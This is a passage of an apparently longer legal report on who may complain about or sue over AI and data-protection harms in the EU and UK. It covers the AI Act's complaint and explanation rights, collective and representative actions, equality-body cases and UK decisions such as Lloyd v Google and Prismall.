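A company's rivals may also have a reason to challenge it. In 2017, a German pharmacist began selling medicines through Amazon, where customers had to enter their names, addresses and details of what they wanted. A competing pharmacist, who was not a customer and had no personal data involved, asked the courts to stop the sales until customers could give explicit consent. He argued that the information was health data, for which the GDPR generally requires such consent.

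According to the CJEU's press release on *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court held that member states may let competitors sue over GDPR breaches as an unfair commercial practice. The GDPR's chapter on remedies neither mentions competitors nor expressly excludes them (Fratini, 2024). The court thought that such suits would strengthen the protection of data subjects and might prevent many infringements. In March 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the pharmacist who had sued a competitor.

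The CJEU also agreed that the orders contained health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else. It was enough that something about a person's health could be deduced from the order with some probability, rather than certainty. A retailer that uses a model to infer illnesses from shopping habits may therefore need explicit consent too, even if the inferences are often wrong.

Competitors have more money than most charities and know the industry. They can sue before any data subject notices a problem. But their standing depends on national unfair competition law, and they choose cases that suit their business. For example, if every employer in a sector buys the same hiring tool, none of them gains by challenging it in court.

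### Complaints under Article 85 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others. Under Article 85, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which checks whether products meet EU rules (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*).

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain, even if the system has not affected them. Recital 170, which explains the article, begins with the remedies that affected people already have under other laws, but it then extends the right to complain to anyone with such grounds, and Article 85 adds no further condition. A charity, a union, a competitor or a researcher who has tested a system can therefore complain. Under the GDPR, by contrast, Article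 77 gives the right to complain only to data subjects.

A complainant has weaker rights under the AI Act than under data protection law. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not require it to investigate, decide by a certain date or tell the complainant what happened. A data protection authority, by contrast, must report on progress and the outcome. Article 85 also gives no right to sue the provider or deployer or to receive compensation, so a complainant who wants either must rely on another law.

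Most complaints go to a national authority. But under the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the firm that trained the model. It also supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that the Office exclusively supervises, the Office has four months to say whether it will, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official text. The Office has no such deadline for responding to individual complainants.

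Companies that build on another firm's general-purpose model have their own right to complain about that firm under Article 89. They must give reasons and identify the provisions they think the firm broke.

### Explanations under Article 86

Article 86 is open to far fewer people than Article 85. It gives a right to an explanation only to a person subject to a decision that a deployer made on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems for recruitment, admission to vocational training and credit scoring. It does not mention tenant screening by private landlords, so a European tenant in Mary Louis's position would probably have to argue that their rental score was a credit score.

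The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page introduces this as a right concerning decisions "made by" high-risk systems. The legal text on the same page is wider and covers decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output". A manager who reads a system's scores and then rejects an applicant herself would still have to explain how she used them.

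That is the main thing Article 86 adds to the GDPR. The GDPR right that CK relied on covers only decisions made without real human involvement. Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR or another EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the article may therefore have little practical effect. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it insists that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

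The article does not entitle the person to a new decision, though, or to information from the provider that designed the system, error rates, or other people's results. The employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that her test answers put her below the cutoff. If the system gave too much weight to answers on which group B tends to do worse, neither she nor her advisers could tell that from her explanation alone. A union that collected explanations from many members might begin to see it.

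### What applies since the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Articles 85 and 86, which are in a different chapter. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026), so both articles now apply.

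A complaint under Article 85 must be about a rule that is in force. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and the Omnibus added a ban on "nudification" apps that applies from 2 December 2026. The transparency rules, which require that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, took effect in August (Kowalski, 2026). But the high-risk duties are not yet in force, so someone who finds that an employer uses a hiring system with poor data or no human oversight cannot yet complain that this breaches them.

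It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 can be used yet. Article 86 covers high-risk systems "listed in Annex III". That list already exists, but Article 6, which classifies the listed systems as high-risk, has been postponed until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so it owes nobody an explanation. An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed specific sections but not Article 86, which would make little sense if they had meant it to have no effect for 16 months.

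Even after 2027, some older high-risk systems may be exempt from the Act. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of a high-risk system that was on the market before the high-risk rules began only if its design changes significantly after that date. On a literal reading, an employer still using an unchanged hiring tool from 2026 would not have to give an explanation under Article 86 in 2030. The purpose of the exemption supports a narrower reading. The Omnibus's preamble describes it as a way for companies to keep selling an existing product without new requirements or certification, and a deployer can explain a decision without changing the product. Public authorities must bring their high-risk systems into line by 2 August 2030, even if their designs have not changed.

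### Compensation for defective AI products

The AI Act contains no right to compensation, but the new Product Liability Directive provides one for some kinds of harm. The directive covers products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, so the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless its developers supply it commercially. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

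Any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim, whether or not they bought it. An heir, an insurer that has already paid the victim, or someone who acts for victims under national or EU law can also claim. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

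These rules would have helped the patients who sued Cigna, but they apply only to certain losses. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of private data. A European parent in Megan Garcia's position could use it to sue the company behind a chatbot. Its preamble rules out claims based solely on financial loss, breach of privacy or discrimination, so a tenant who pays higher rent or an applicant who loses a training place could not use it.

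In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who have to prove fault, and gave discrimination by a recruitment system as an example of what it would cover. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

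The loss is limited for the 700 rejected applicants. The presumption would have linked the employer's fault to their low scores, but each applicant would still have had to prove that an unbiased score would have won her a place. The disclosure rules might have helped more, because they could have given an expert the data needed to run the applications again.

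## Can EU consumer, worker and equality bodies sue for people who are not identified?

An organisation in the EU can often ask a court to stop an unlawful AI practice without naming anyone the practice has harmed. Winning money for those people is much harder. Which organisation can sue, and under which law, depends on whether the system affects people as consumers, as workers or as members of a group that equality law protects.

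### The Representative Actions Directive

The main route for consumers is *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), known as the Representative Actions Directive. It requires every member state to let qualified entities sue traders that break any EU law on its list, which includes the GDPR, if the breach harms or may harm consumers' collective interests.

Each member state designates its own qualified entities, which are typically consumer organisations but can also be public bodies. An organisation that wants to sue in other member states must be a solvent non-profit whose stated purpose includes protecting consumers, and it must have publicly worked to protect them for at least 12 months. It must also disclose its sources of funding and prevent anyone with a financial interest in a case from influencing it. Courts in those states must accept its official listing as proof of standing, but they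 can still examine whether a particular case fits its purpose. For domestic cases, each member state sets its own criteria and may designate an organisation for a single case.

Rijo counts 88 qualified entities in the EU (*Explaining qualified entity*, 2026). The law firm Houthoff counts nine in the Netherlands, five of which specialise in privacy (*Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity*, 2026).

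To get an injunction, a qualified entity must show that the trader's practice breaches one of the listed laws. It does not need a mandate from any consumer, and it does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the trader was careless. Suppose a bank sets interest rates with a model that uses personal data unlawfully. A qualified entity could ask a court to stop the practice without finding a customer who paid too much. National law may require the entity to approach the bank first, but it can sue if the breach continues for two weeks after that.

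Compensation requires more information about the people affected. The court's order must at least describe the group entitled to the money. Each member state decides whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but people who live outside the country where the case is brought must always opt in. The directive does not change the rules on damages, so if national law requires each customer to prove that the model raised her own interest rate, that requirement still applies when a qualified entity sues.

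### Breaches of the AI Act

Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the directive's list. A consumer organisation can therefore take a company to court over a breach of the Act, whereas Article 85 only lets it complain to an authority. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 110* page, gives qualified entities no other powers.

Article 110 has applied since 2 August 2026, but cases before December 2027, like complaints, will mostly be about banned practices and transparency. After that, a consumer organisation could also challenge a credit-scoring system whose provider had not checked the training data for bias. Statistics about groups of borrowers would be good evidence of this.

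A German court has rejected the argument that only regulators can enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in OLG Bamberg's *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (2026). A Bavarian consumer association had sued TikTok over the system that selects videos for users. The court ordered TikTok to make it easier for users to stop that system from using their personal data, according to heise online's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg*. The court's reasoning should also apply if a company argues that only regulators can enforce the AI Act, because the EU added both laws to the directive's list in the same way.

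### People who are not consumers

The directive defines a consumer as a person acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. A post on the academic blog Transformative Private Law gives three examples of people this definition leaves out: workers scored by an employer, students ranked by a university for admission, and benefit claimants flagged by a computer for possible fraud. The 700 people whom the employer turned down for the training scheme probably would not count as consumers either, because they applied to advance their careers.

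The defendant must also be a trader, which a benefits office normally is not. A tenant such as Mary Louis would count as a consumer, but the directive's list of laws does not include the EU's equality directives. A consumer organisation acting for tenants like her would therefore have to base its claim on a breach of a listed law, such as the GDPR, rather than on disparate impact alone.

Member states can go further than the directive. In the Netherlands, a foundation or association can sue for any group of people with similar interests. Civil society groups used an earlier version of the Dutch law to challenge SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud.

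### Ten million internet users and a website's "likes"

Since 2020, the Dutch law on collective actions (WAMCA) has also allowed organisations to claim damages. A judgment binds everyone in the group who lives in the Netherlands unless they opt out. They have one chance to do so after the court appoints an organisation to represent them, and another if the parties settle.

The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, used WAMCA to sue the software companies Oracle and Salesforce. It accuses them of tracking people with cookies, combining that data with offline information and selling the resulting profiles to advertisers. It seeks €10 billion for about 10 million Dutch internet users, most of whom presumably don't know what is in their profiles.

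The case is still at the standing stage. WAMCA requires an organisation to be sufficiently representative of the group. The Amsterdam District Court found that the foundation was not, but the Court of Appeal accepted it because a "not insignificant number" of people supported the case. The foundation's evidence of support included "likes" on its website.

On 17 July 2026, the Dutch Supreme Court held that this threshold was too low. As Houthoff explains, the organisation needs the support of a sufficiently large proportion of the group because the judgment will bind people who never chose to take part. Supporters do not have to be members or register for the case. If they are a balanced reflection of the whole group, a court can infer that the group supports the organisation. Endorsements from other organisations also count. Anonymous likes are not enough, because nobody can check that they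 come from people in the group.

The court did not specify a percentage, so how much support is enough remains an open question, as the law firm Wijn & Stael's *De Hoge Raad verduidelijkt bepaalde aspecten van ontvankelijkheid onder de WAMCA* (2026) points out. The requirement is hard to meet in cases about hidden profiling, because people are unlikely to support a case about something they have never noticed. An organisation could respond by recruiting a smaller but varied set of users who have obtained their own data.

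The Hague Court of Appeal now has to reconsider how representative the foundation is and whether the users' claims for financial loss are similar enough to hear together. If the foundation succeeds there, its claim may still depend on whether people who don't opt out have given it a mandate, because Article 80 of the GDPR does not let an organisation claim compensation without one.

A Rotterdam court put that question to the CJEU in a similar case against Amazon. *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out the court's questions, which the CJEU had not answered by August 2026. The Dutch view is that Article 80 allows these claims. According to the *Applied country report The Netherlands* (2024), the country's GDPR legislation lets people object to being represented, which amounts to a right to opt out.

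Both sides of the academic debate have appeared on the blog Transformative Private Law. The post about workers and benefit claimants says that compensation claims without a mandate are unlawful. Another post argues that a mandate can take different forms, including appropriate signs of support combined with a choice about whether to be bound by the result. It relies on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, since few people would sue individually over a small loss they can hardly detect. That is a good reason to want opt-out claims, but this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "mandate" to include people who have never heard of the case.

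### Are the users' claims similar enough?

The Dutch foundation SOMI, a qualified entity in the Netherlands, has sued the social media company X there and in Germany. In Germany it sought at least €750 per user over tracking, personalised advertising and a software fault that exposed contact details. Under the German law that implements the directive, consumers opt in through a public register. If the claim succeeds, an administrator pays everyone who provides the proof the court specified, without assessing individual harm.

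On 30 April 2026, the Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed the claim because the users' claims were not similar enough. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026), the court reasoned that a user's distress or loss of control depends on things such as how sensitive the data was, how long she used X and what she had already made public. The court refused to base damages on an average user or to award everyone a minimum sum. SOMI can appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

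Dutch courts have been more receptive. According to the law firm CMS, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in October 2025, in a case against TikTok, that organisations can in principle claim collectively for non-financial privacy harm. SOMI (2026) later announced that the Amsterdam District Court had let its case against X proceed for all Dutch users. That case covers data breaches, hate speech and unlawful microtargeting (choosing small groups of people to receive particular messages). The court had first required SOMI to show that it could pay for the case and that its funders did not control it.

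The Berlin approach would also seriously hinder compensation for a lost chance, which relies on giving everyone in a group the same probability. The approach matters less if everyone's loss is nearly identical, as when a pricing system overcharges every customer by the same amount.

### Cases about AI systems since 2025

The clearest success so far is a Dutch case about Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late 2025, X began letting users edit pictures with Grok, and many used it to create sexual images of real people without their consent. Offlimits, a foundation that works against online abuse, sued xAI and X, relying on WAMCA (Offlimits, *Summons in Summary Proceedings*, 24 February 2026). On 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court ordered the companies to stop generating and distributing nonconsensual sexual images of people who live in the Netherlands (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court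 issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*).

Disobeying the order costs €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the companies must switch the function off worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live. The order is preliminary, but the foundation obtained it within about a month. The case also shows an advantage of the Dutch law over the directive, because someone whose photograph a stranger has altered may never have used Grok, so it is doubtful whether she counts as a consumer in relation to xAI.

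A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sought an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne dismissed the application on 23 May 2025, four days before the training began, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The court's provisional view was that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the data, which can make processing lawful under the GDPR. The court did not dismiss the application for lack of standing.

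SOMI has brought several larger claims in Germany. In February 2025, days after the AI Act's first bans took effect, it sued TikTok, arguing that the app's recommendation system is manipulative AI of the kind the Act forbids. *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025), from SOMI's lawyers at Spirit Legal, puts the number of German users at about 20 million and the claim at €500 to €2,000 each, or at least €10 billion in total if everyone joined. MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reports that SOMI sued Meta a year later over AI training and the "addictive design" of its chatbot. If Germany's Federal Court of Justice agrees with the Berlin court about similarity, both damages claims will be in difficulty, since teenagers and adults presumably react differently to an addictive app.

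### Discrimination cases without a victim

Equality law covers workers as well as consumers, and in some countries an organisation can sue under it even when no victim has come forward. The leading case is *Feryn*, which the CJEU decided in 2008. Feryn, a Belgian company that installed garage doors, was looking for fitters when one of its directors said publicly that it would not hire people of Moroccan origin because customers did not want them in their homes. Belgium's public equality body sued. A Brussels labour court dismissed the case because there was no sign that Feryn had rejected an applicant for that reason.

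The CJEU held that the statement itself was direct discrimination because it was likely to discourage people from applying. EU law does not require an identifiable complainant, and member states may let an equality body or association sue without one. The penalty must still be effective. A court could, for example, publicise its finding, order the employer to stop or award damages to the body that sued.

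*NH* (2020) began when an Italian lawyer said in a radio interview that he would not want to hire a gay person at his firm, which was not recruiting at the time. An association of lawyers who defend LGBTI people sued, and an Italian court ordered him to pay it €10,000. The CJEU held that Italy could give the association standing, and damages where appropriate, even though nobody had applied for a job. The remark had to have a real connection to the firm's hiring policy, and whether it did depended on who the speaker was, what he said and in what context.

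Both judgments leave the choice to member states. The equality directives require only that associations be able to act for or support a complainant who consents. Both defendants had also stated their prejudice publicly, whereas companies seldom disclose what their software does. An organisation challenging an algorithm therefore usually has to establish how the system treats people before it can argue that the treatment is discriminatory.

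### The Deliveroo ruling

Three local branches of the Italian union federation CGIL sued Deliveroo in Bologna on behalf of riders who were not identified. Deliveroo's riders booked their shifts for the following week through an app. Each Monday, the riders with the best scores could book from 11 in the morning, a second group from 3 in the afternoon and everyone else from 5, when the best shifts were often gone. The score depended on how reliably riders turned up for shifts they had booked and how often they worked at the busiest times.

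A rider who missed a shift or cancelled it with less than 24 hours' notice could lose points, whatever the reason. The unions argued that this penalised riders who went on strike. Under Italian law, a union can sue over collective discrimination if the people harmed are not directly and immediately identifiable. The unions therefore did not have to name a rider who had lost work because of a strike.

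On 31 December 2020 the Bologna court ruled for the unions. It treated union activity as a form of belief, which EU and Italian equality law protect, and held that the ranking system indirectly discriminated because it ignored the reasons for absences. Under equality law, once the facts suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it. Deliveroo had not shown how the algorithm calculated the scores, and the court held this against the company. In the American case against Cigna, the lack of records counted against the patients.

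The court ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling and pay the unions €50,000. By then the company had replaced the booking system. The riders received none of this money, and those who had lost earnings would have had to bring their own claims. In the training scheme, an Italian union could use the same rule to challenge the biased score if group B were a protected group.

### The 2024 directives on equality bodies

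Two directives of May 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies, the public institutions that each member state must maintain to promote equal treatment. Directive 2024/1500 covers equality between women and men at work. Directive 2024/1499 covers discrimination based on race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, as well as sex discrimination in social security and access to goods and services.

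Under both directives, an equality body must be able to give its views to a court in a discrimination case. It must also have at least one of three powers: to sue on behalf of victims, to join a case in support of victims, or to sue in its own name in the public interest. Only the third allows a case like *Feryn*. A member state that granted only one of the first two by the deadline of 19 June 2026 has met this requirement, but its equality body will still need an identified victim to challenge a hiring algorithm.

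### Do inferred groups fall between these laws?

The first Transformative Private Law post argues that EU rules leave a gap in protection for groups that a model infers from data, such as borrowers whom a lender charges more because they fill in forms late at night. The AI Act repeatedly mentions risks to "persons or groups of persons" but has no rule on standing for those groups. They must rely on the GDPR, which gives rights to identifiable individuals, or on the Representative Actions Directive, which protects consumers. The author thinks an inferred group will struggle to win compensation under either law, because nobody knows who belongs to it and its membership changes as the model receives new data.

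The late-night borrowers are in a better position than this suggests. They are consumers, and the lender processes their personal data when it scores them. If the scoring breaches the GDPR, a qualified entity can seek an injunction without naming any of them, as the author accepts. The borrowers may not know they are in the group, but the lender's records should show the scores it gave and what it charged. With access to those records, a court could describe the group precisely enough to award compensation.

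Equality law covers some of the other cases. If an employer's hiring model marks down people who apply late at night, and those people are disproportionately women with young children, the practice may be indirect sex discrimination. In countries that allow cases without an identified victim, a union or equality body could challenge it, even though the applicants are not consumers. The first post concentrates on data protection, consumer law and the AI Act, so it understates what organisations can do for workers.

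A gap remains where an inferred group does not overlap with a protected one. If the same model marked down applicants who use an old web browser, a union might have no discrimination claim, and the Representative Actions Directive would not apply. The union could still rely on the GDPR if the employer had processed the applicants' data unlawfully and national law let the union sue. Otherwise, the employer might have done nothing unlawful, and better rules on standing would not help. The author acknowledges this, describing the challenge as "procedural as much as substantive".

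The post proposes opt-out claims, a lower threshold for showing that an organisation has support, and grouping claimants by the type of harm they suffered. Grouping claimants this way may work better in Amsterdam than in Berlin, where the court wanted to consider each user's circumstances. The post also suggested using anonymous likes as evidence of support, but the Dutch Supreme Court has since rejected them. Opt-out claims for data protection breaches now depend on how the CJEU answers the Rotterdam court in the Amazon case.

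## Who can bring a data or group claim in the UK?

People in the UK harmed by an AI system usually have to sue in their own names or authorise somebody to sue for them. Article 80(1) of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU, lets a non-profit body act for data subjects who give it a mandate. But the UK has never used the option in Article 80(2) to let such bodies act without a mandate. Anyone claiming money for everyone a system affected has to find another route, and the only one that has worked on an opt-out basis covers breaches of competition law.

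### Acting for people who give a mandate

Under section 187 of the Data Protection Act 2018, as under the EU rules, a body representing other people must have objectives in the public interest and be active in protecting people's data rights. Its constitution must also require it to spend its income on charitable or public purposes and bar it from distributing its assets to its members. A qualifying body can complain to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and can go to court. It can also claim compensation for the people it represents; in the EU, each member state decides whether to allow this. Section 188 lets ministers make rules for combining several people's claims in one case.

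The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, tried representing people who complained that a political party had ignored their requests for their data during the 2019 election. The group's *Representative actions under the UK GDPR* reports that some of these people had thrown away letters needed as evidence, and others were slow to answer emails. The work took the equivalent of one employee's time for a month, although the dispute ended without litigation. In court, the group would also have risked paying the other side's costs if it lost.

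### Why the government rejected claims without a mandate

Section 189 of the Act required the government to review these rules and consider adopting Article 80(2). The review received 345 responses in autumn 2020. Privacy, consumer and children's groups mostly wanted the change, and business groups opposed it. In February 2021 the government decided against adopting Article 80(2) (UK Government, 2021).

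The government's main reason was that the ICO could already deal with widespread breaches. The regulator had looked into police use of live facial recognition, for example, after non-profit groups raised concerns without a mandate from anyone. The government also worried about the workload of the courts and the ICO, and about higher legal and insurance costs for businesses at a time of economic uncertainty. Business groups argued that opt-out claims benefit law firms and their funders more than the public, and that nobody should bring a claim for people without their knowledge. Privacy groups replied that publicity would give people the chance to opt out.

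The ICO was receiving about 40,000 complaints a year from individuals, but civil society organisations had brought it fewer than 100 cases since May 2018. Most respondents knew of no court claim under Article 80(1). Both sides could use this evidence, because it might mean that people did not need an organisation to represent them or that the mandate requirement was putting them off. The ICO broadly supported the aim of Article 80(2).

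In the Open Rights Group's best example, the campaign group Privacy International found in 2019 that some mental health websites loaded advertising trackers before visitors could agree or refuse. No visitor gave Privacy International a mandate to complain, probably because of the stigma attached to mental illness, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Government's own goals on data privacy*. Stigma could also deter an insurer's customers from authorising a complaint if its model inferred that they were depressed.

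Two of the government's reasons look weaker now. It had pointed to *Lloyd v Google*, then on its way to the Supreme Court, as a sign that existing court rules might allow a form of collective claim, but Lloyd's claim failed nine months later. The government also relied on the ICO to take action. *DUA Bill* (Mariano delli Santi, 2025), the Open Rights Group's evidence to Parliament, cites a freedom of information response showing that the ICO took "regulatory action" on one of the 25,582 data protection complaints it received in 2024. That figure may leave out complaints that the ICO resolved informally, but it suggests that a complainant should not count on formal enforcement.

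### What the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed

Campaigners have since tried to get Article 80(2) into new legislation. The Open Data Institute's briefing *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Lords committee stage* supported an amendment that would have done this, but Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election before passing the bill. When the new government introduced its Data (Use and Access) Bill, delli Santi's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2024) called for the same change.

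Two members of the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed "data communities", which would exercise people's data rights on their behalf. The minister, Baroness Jones, replied that the UK GDPR already allows people to authorise others to exercise certain rights for them (Hansard's *Grand Committee*, 2024). Lord Clement-Jones also wanted to move data protection cases from the courts to tribunals, which charge no fees and are easier to use without a lawyer. The government resisted this too, and he withdrew the amendments (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*).

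The bill became law in June 2025 without adopting Article 80(2) or creating data communities, but it changed what people can complain about. Organisations can now generally make the fully automated decisions that Article 22 used to restrict, provided the decisions do not rely on sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and ask for human review. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software has the same standing as before but may have a weaker case.

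The Act also lets organisations limit their search to what is reasonable and proportionate when they answer a request for personal data. Delli Santi warned that this would reward companies whose AI systems are hard to search. The minister said the rule only reflected existing law.

### *Good Law Project v Reform UK*

The first major court test of Article 80(1) is about requests for personal data and does not involve an AI system. Before the general election of July 2024, the Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings legal cases, offered the public an online tool for asking political parties what data they held on the sender and telling them to stop using it. Reform UK received these requests from 1,746 people and missed the one-month deadline for replying. In October it told them that it had no record of them apart from the request itself, and that any election leaflet they had received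 relied on the electoral roll, which it said was exempt from such requests.

The Good Law Project sued Reform in March 2025 on behalf of 51 of these people. It wants fuller answers and compensation for the worry and uncertainty it says Reform caused them. Reform asked the High Court to strike out the claim or decide it without a trial, arguing mainly that the Good Law Project had no standing.

*Good Law Project Ltd v Reform UK Party Ltd* (2026) sets out Reform's objections. Reform said the Good Law Project's articles of association were incompatible with section 187 because they allow certain payments to directors and members. One of the group's aims is to address "imbalances of economic power" in how the law applies, which Reform called a sectional interest. Reform also said the group was not active in data protection and was using it only as a means to an end. Reform found it "telling"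 that the group had chosen not to become a community interest company, a regulated type of company that Reform accepted would qualify.

Mr Justice Murray refused Reform's application on 19 June 2026. He reasoned that a group that pays a director a fair price for goods is still spending the money on its own purposes, as it would be if it paid an outside supplier. Reasonable disagreement about what is in the public interest was not a ground for ending the case early. Section 187 requires a body to be active in data protection, but the body's constitution need not mention the field, and the group had produced enough evidence of its activity to justify a trial. Reform also called the claim politically motivated. Murray replied that such a motive, even if it existed, would not make the claim an abuse, because the case was essentially about the 51 people's own rights.

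The Good Law Project has not yet established its standing. Murray could have struck out the claim only if he found it was bound to fail, or decided it without a trial only if he found it had no real prospect of success. He decided only that the group had a reasonable argument, which the trial judge could still reject. He also found defects in the mandates, especially on compensation, which the group should correct before the trial.

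11KBW's *Andrew Sharland KC successful before the High Court*, a notice from the chambers of the group's lead barrister, calls the Reform case the first representative action under Article 80 of the UK GDPR. But the government's 2021 response mentions an earlier one, apparently under the same article, in which the Open Rights Group asked a tribunal to make the ICO progress a complaint about online advertising. The Reform case does seem to be the first against an organisation that holds the data.

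### How an organisation could use Article 80 against an AI system

If Murray's reading of section 187 still stands after the trial, a housing charity or trade union might be able to represent people even though data protection is only part of its work. The Open Rights Group's guide suggests credit ranking, automated hiring and firing, and visa algorithms as possible subjects.

Requests for personal data could also help uncover statistical harm. Suppose a union obtained mandates from several hundred applicants to the training scheme and asked the employer for their scores. It could then compare the scores of group A and group B. The union would need successful applicants as well as rejected ones, and those who volunteered might not be typical. Even so, a large gap between the groups would justify asking the court to order the employer to disclose the other applicants' scores.

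The names of the 51 people in the Reform case are in a confidential appendix, which may offer some reassurance to people who worry about stigma. But each of the 51 still had to know about the problem and agree to take part.

### Why opt-out claims for damages fail

The court rules in England and Wales let one person sue on behalf of everyone with the "same interest" in a claim, without asking them first. Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer group Which?, tried to use this rule against Google. He alleged that Google had secretly tracked about 4 million iPhone users through their web browser in 2011 and 2012, and he claimed £750 for each, about £3 billion in total. He argued that all the users had lost control of their data and deserved the same sum for that, to avoid examining each user's experience.

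The Supreme Court rejected the claim in November 2021. It held that under the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied at the time of the tracking, a breach did not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Each user had to show financial loss or distress, which would vary from person to person, so the users did not have the same interest in a claim for damages. Freshfields' *Data and tech* (2024) reports that lawyers widely assume the courts would take the same approach under the UK GDPR.

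In *Prismall v Google and DeepMind*, Andrew Prismall tried to avoid this problem by suing for misuse of private information, a different cause of action for which courts can award damages for loss of control. He sued on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose medical records had gone to the two companies between 2015 and 2017. He alleged that the companies had used the records for their own commercial purposes.

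The Court of Appeal dismissed the case in December 2024. A&O Shearman's *End Of The Road For Representative Actions In English Data Claims* (2025) explains that the court considered the weakest claim any member of the group might have, which it called the "lowest common denominator". Some patients' records contained only trivial information, and some patients had talked about their treatment in the press. Such patients might have had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Because all 1.6 million patients had to share the same claim, it failed for everybody.

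The same reasoning would defeat an opt-out claim for the 700 applicants the employer rejected for the training scheme. An unbiased system would also have rejected 500 of them, so the lowest common denominator is a person who lost no place and may not have felt any distress. The calculation therefore leaves out the 200 places the group lost.

In *Lloyd*, the Supreme Court left open a two-stage claim in which a representative could first ask for a declaration that the defendant broke the law, and group members could then claim damages individually. This would suit a case about an AI system that treats everyone in the same unlawful way. But the first stage produces no money, and the claims that follow may each be worth very little, so investors have little reason to fund such a case.

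Claimants can also join together by opting in. Under a group litigation order, the court manages similar claims together, but lawyers must first check and register each claimant. Alternatively, the court can decide a few lead claimants' cases, which is cheaper and can guide settlements for the rest. Scotland has had its own opt-in group procedure since 2020.

### Small harms after *Farley v Paymaster*

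More than 400 current and former Sussex Police officers sued together in *Farley v Paymaster* after their pension administrator posted their annual statements to old addresses. The High Court allowed only 14 claims to continue, because the other claimants had no arguable case that somebody else had opened the envelope.

In August 2025, the Court of Appeal held that the officers did not have to prove that anyone had read their statements. It also held that data protection claims have no minimum level of seriousness, in line with the CJEU's *Österreichische Post* ruling on the man whose political leanings an algorithm had guessed. Fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage if it is well founded, but not if purely speculative.

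Someone who learns that an employer scored her unlawfully can therefore claim for fairly minor distress. But *Farley* does not revive opt-out claims, because the court still has to consider whether each person was afraid and had good reason to be. The ruling applies only to data protection, so a claim for misuse of private information, like Prismall's, still has to pass a threshold of seriousness.

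### Opt-out claims under competition law

The Consumer Rights Act 2015 introduced opt-out claims in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The person who brings the claim does not have to belong to the group, but the tribunal must authorise them to represent it. The members' claims need only raise the same, similar or related issues. The tribunal can also award a sum for the whole group without working out what each member lost. Lloyd and the patients' representative needed this kind of award but could not get it.

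None of these claims had concluded when the government cited them in its 2021 review. In October 2025 the tribunal found that Apple had abused its dominant position by overcharging for apps, in a case worth up to £1.5 billion to British customers. It has also allowed a legal academic, Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, to sue Meta on behalf of about 45 million Facebook users. She argues that Meta used its market power to make users hand over too much data. Her claim is close to a data protection complaint, but she has to prove that Meta abused a dominant position.

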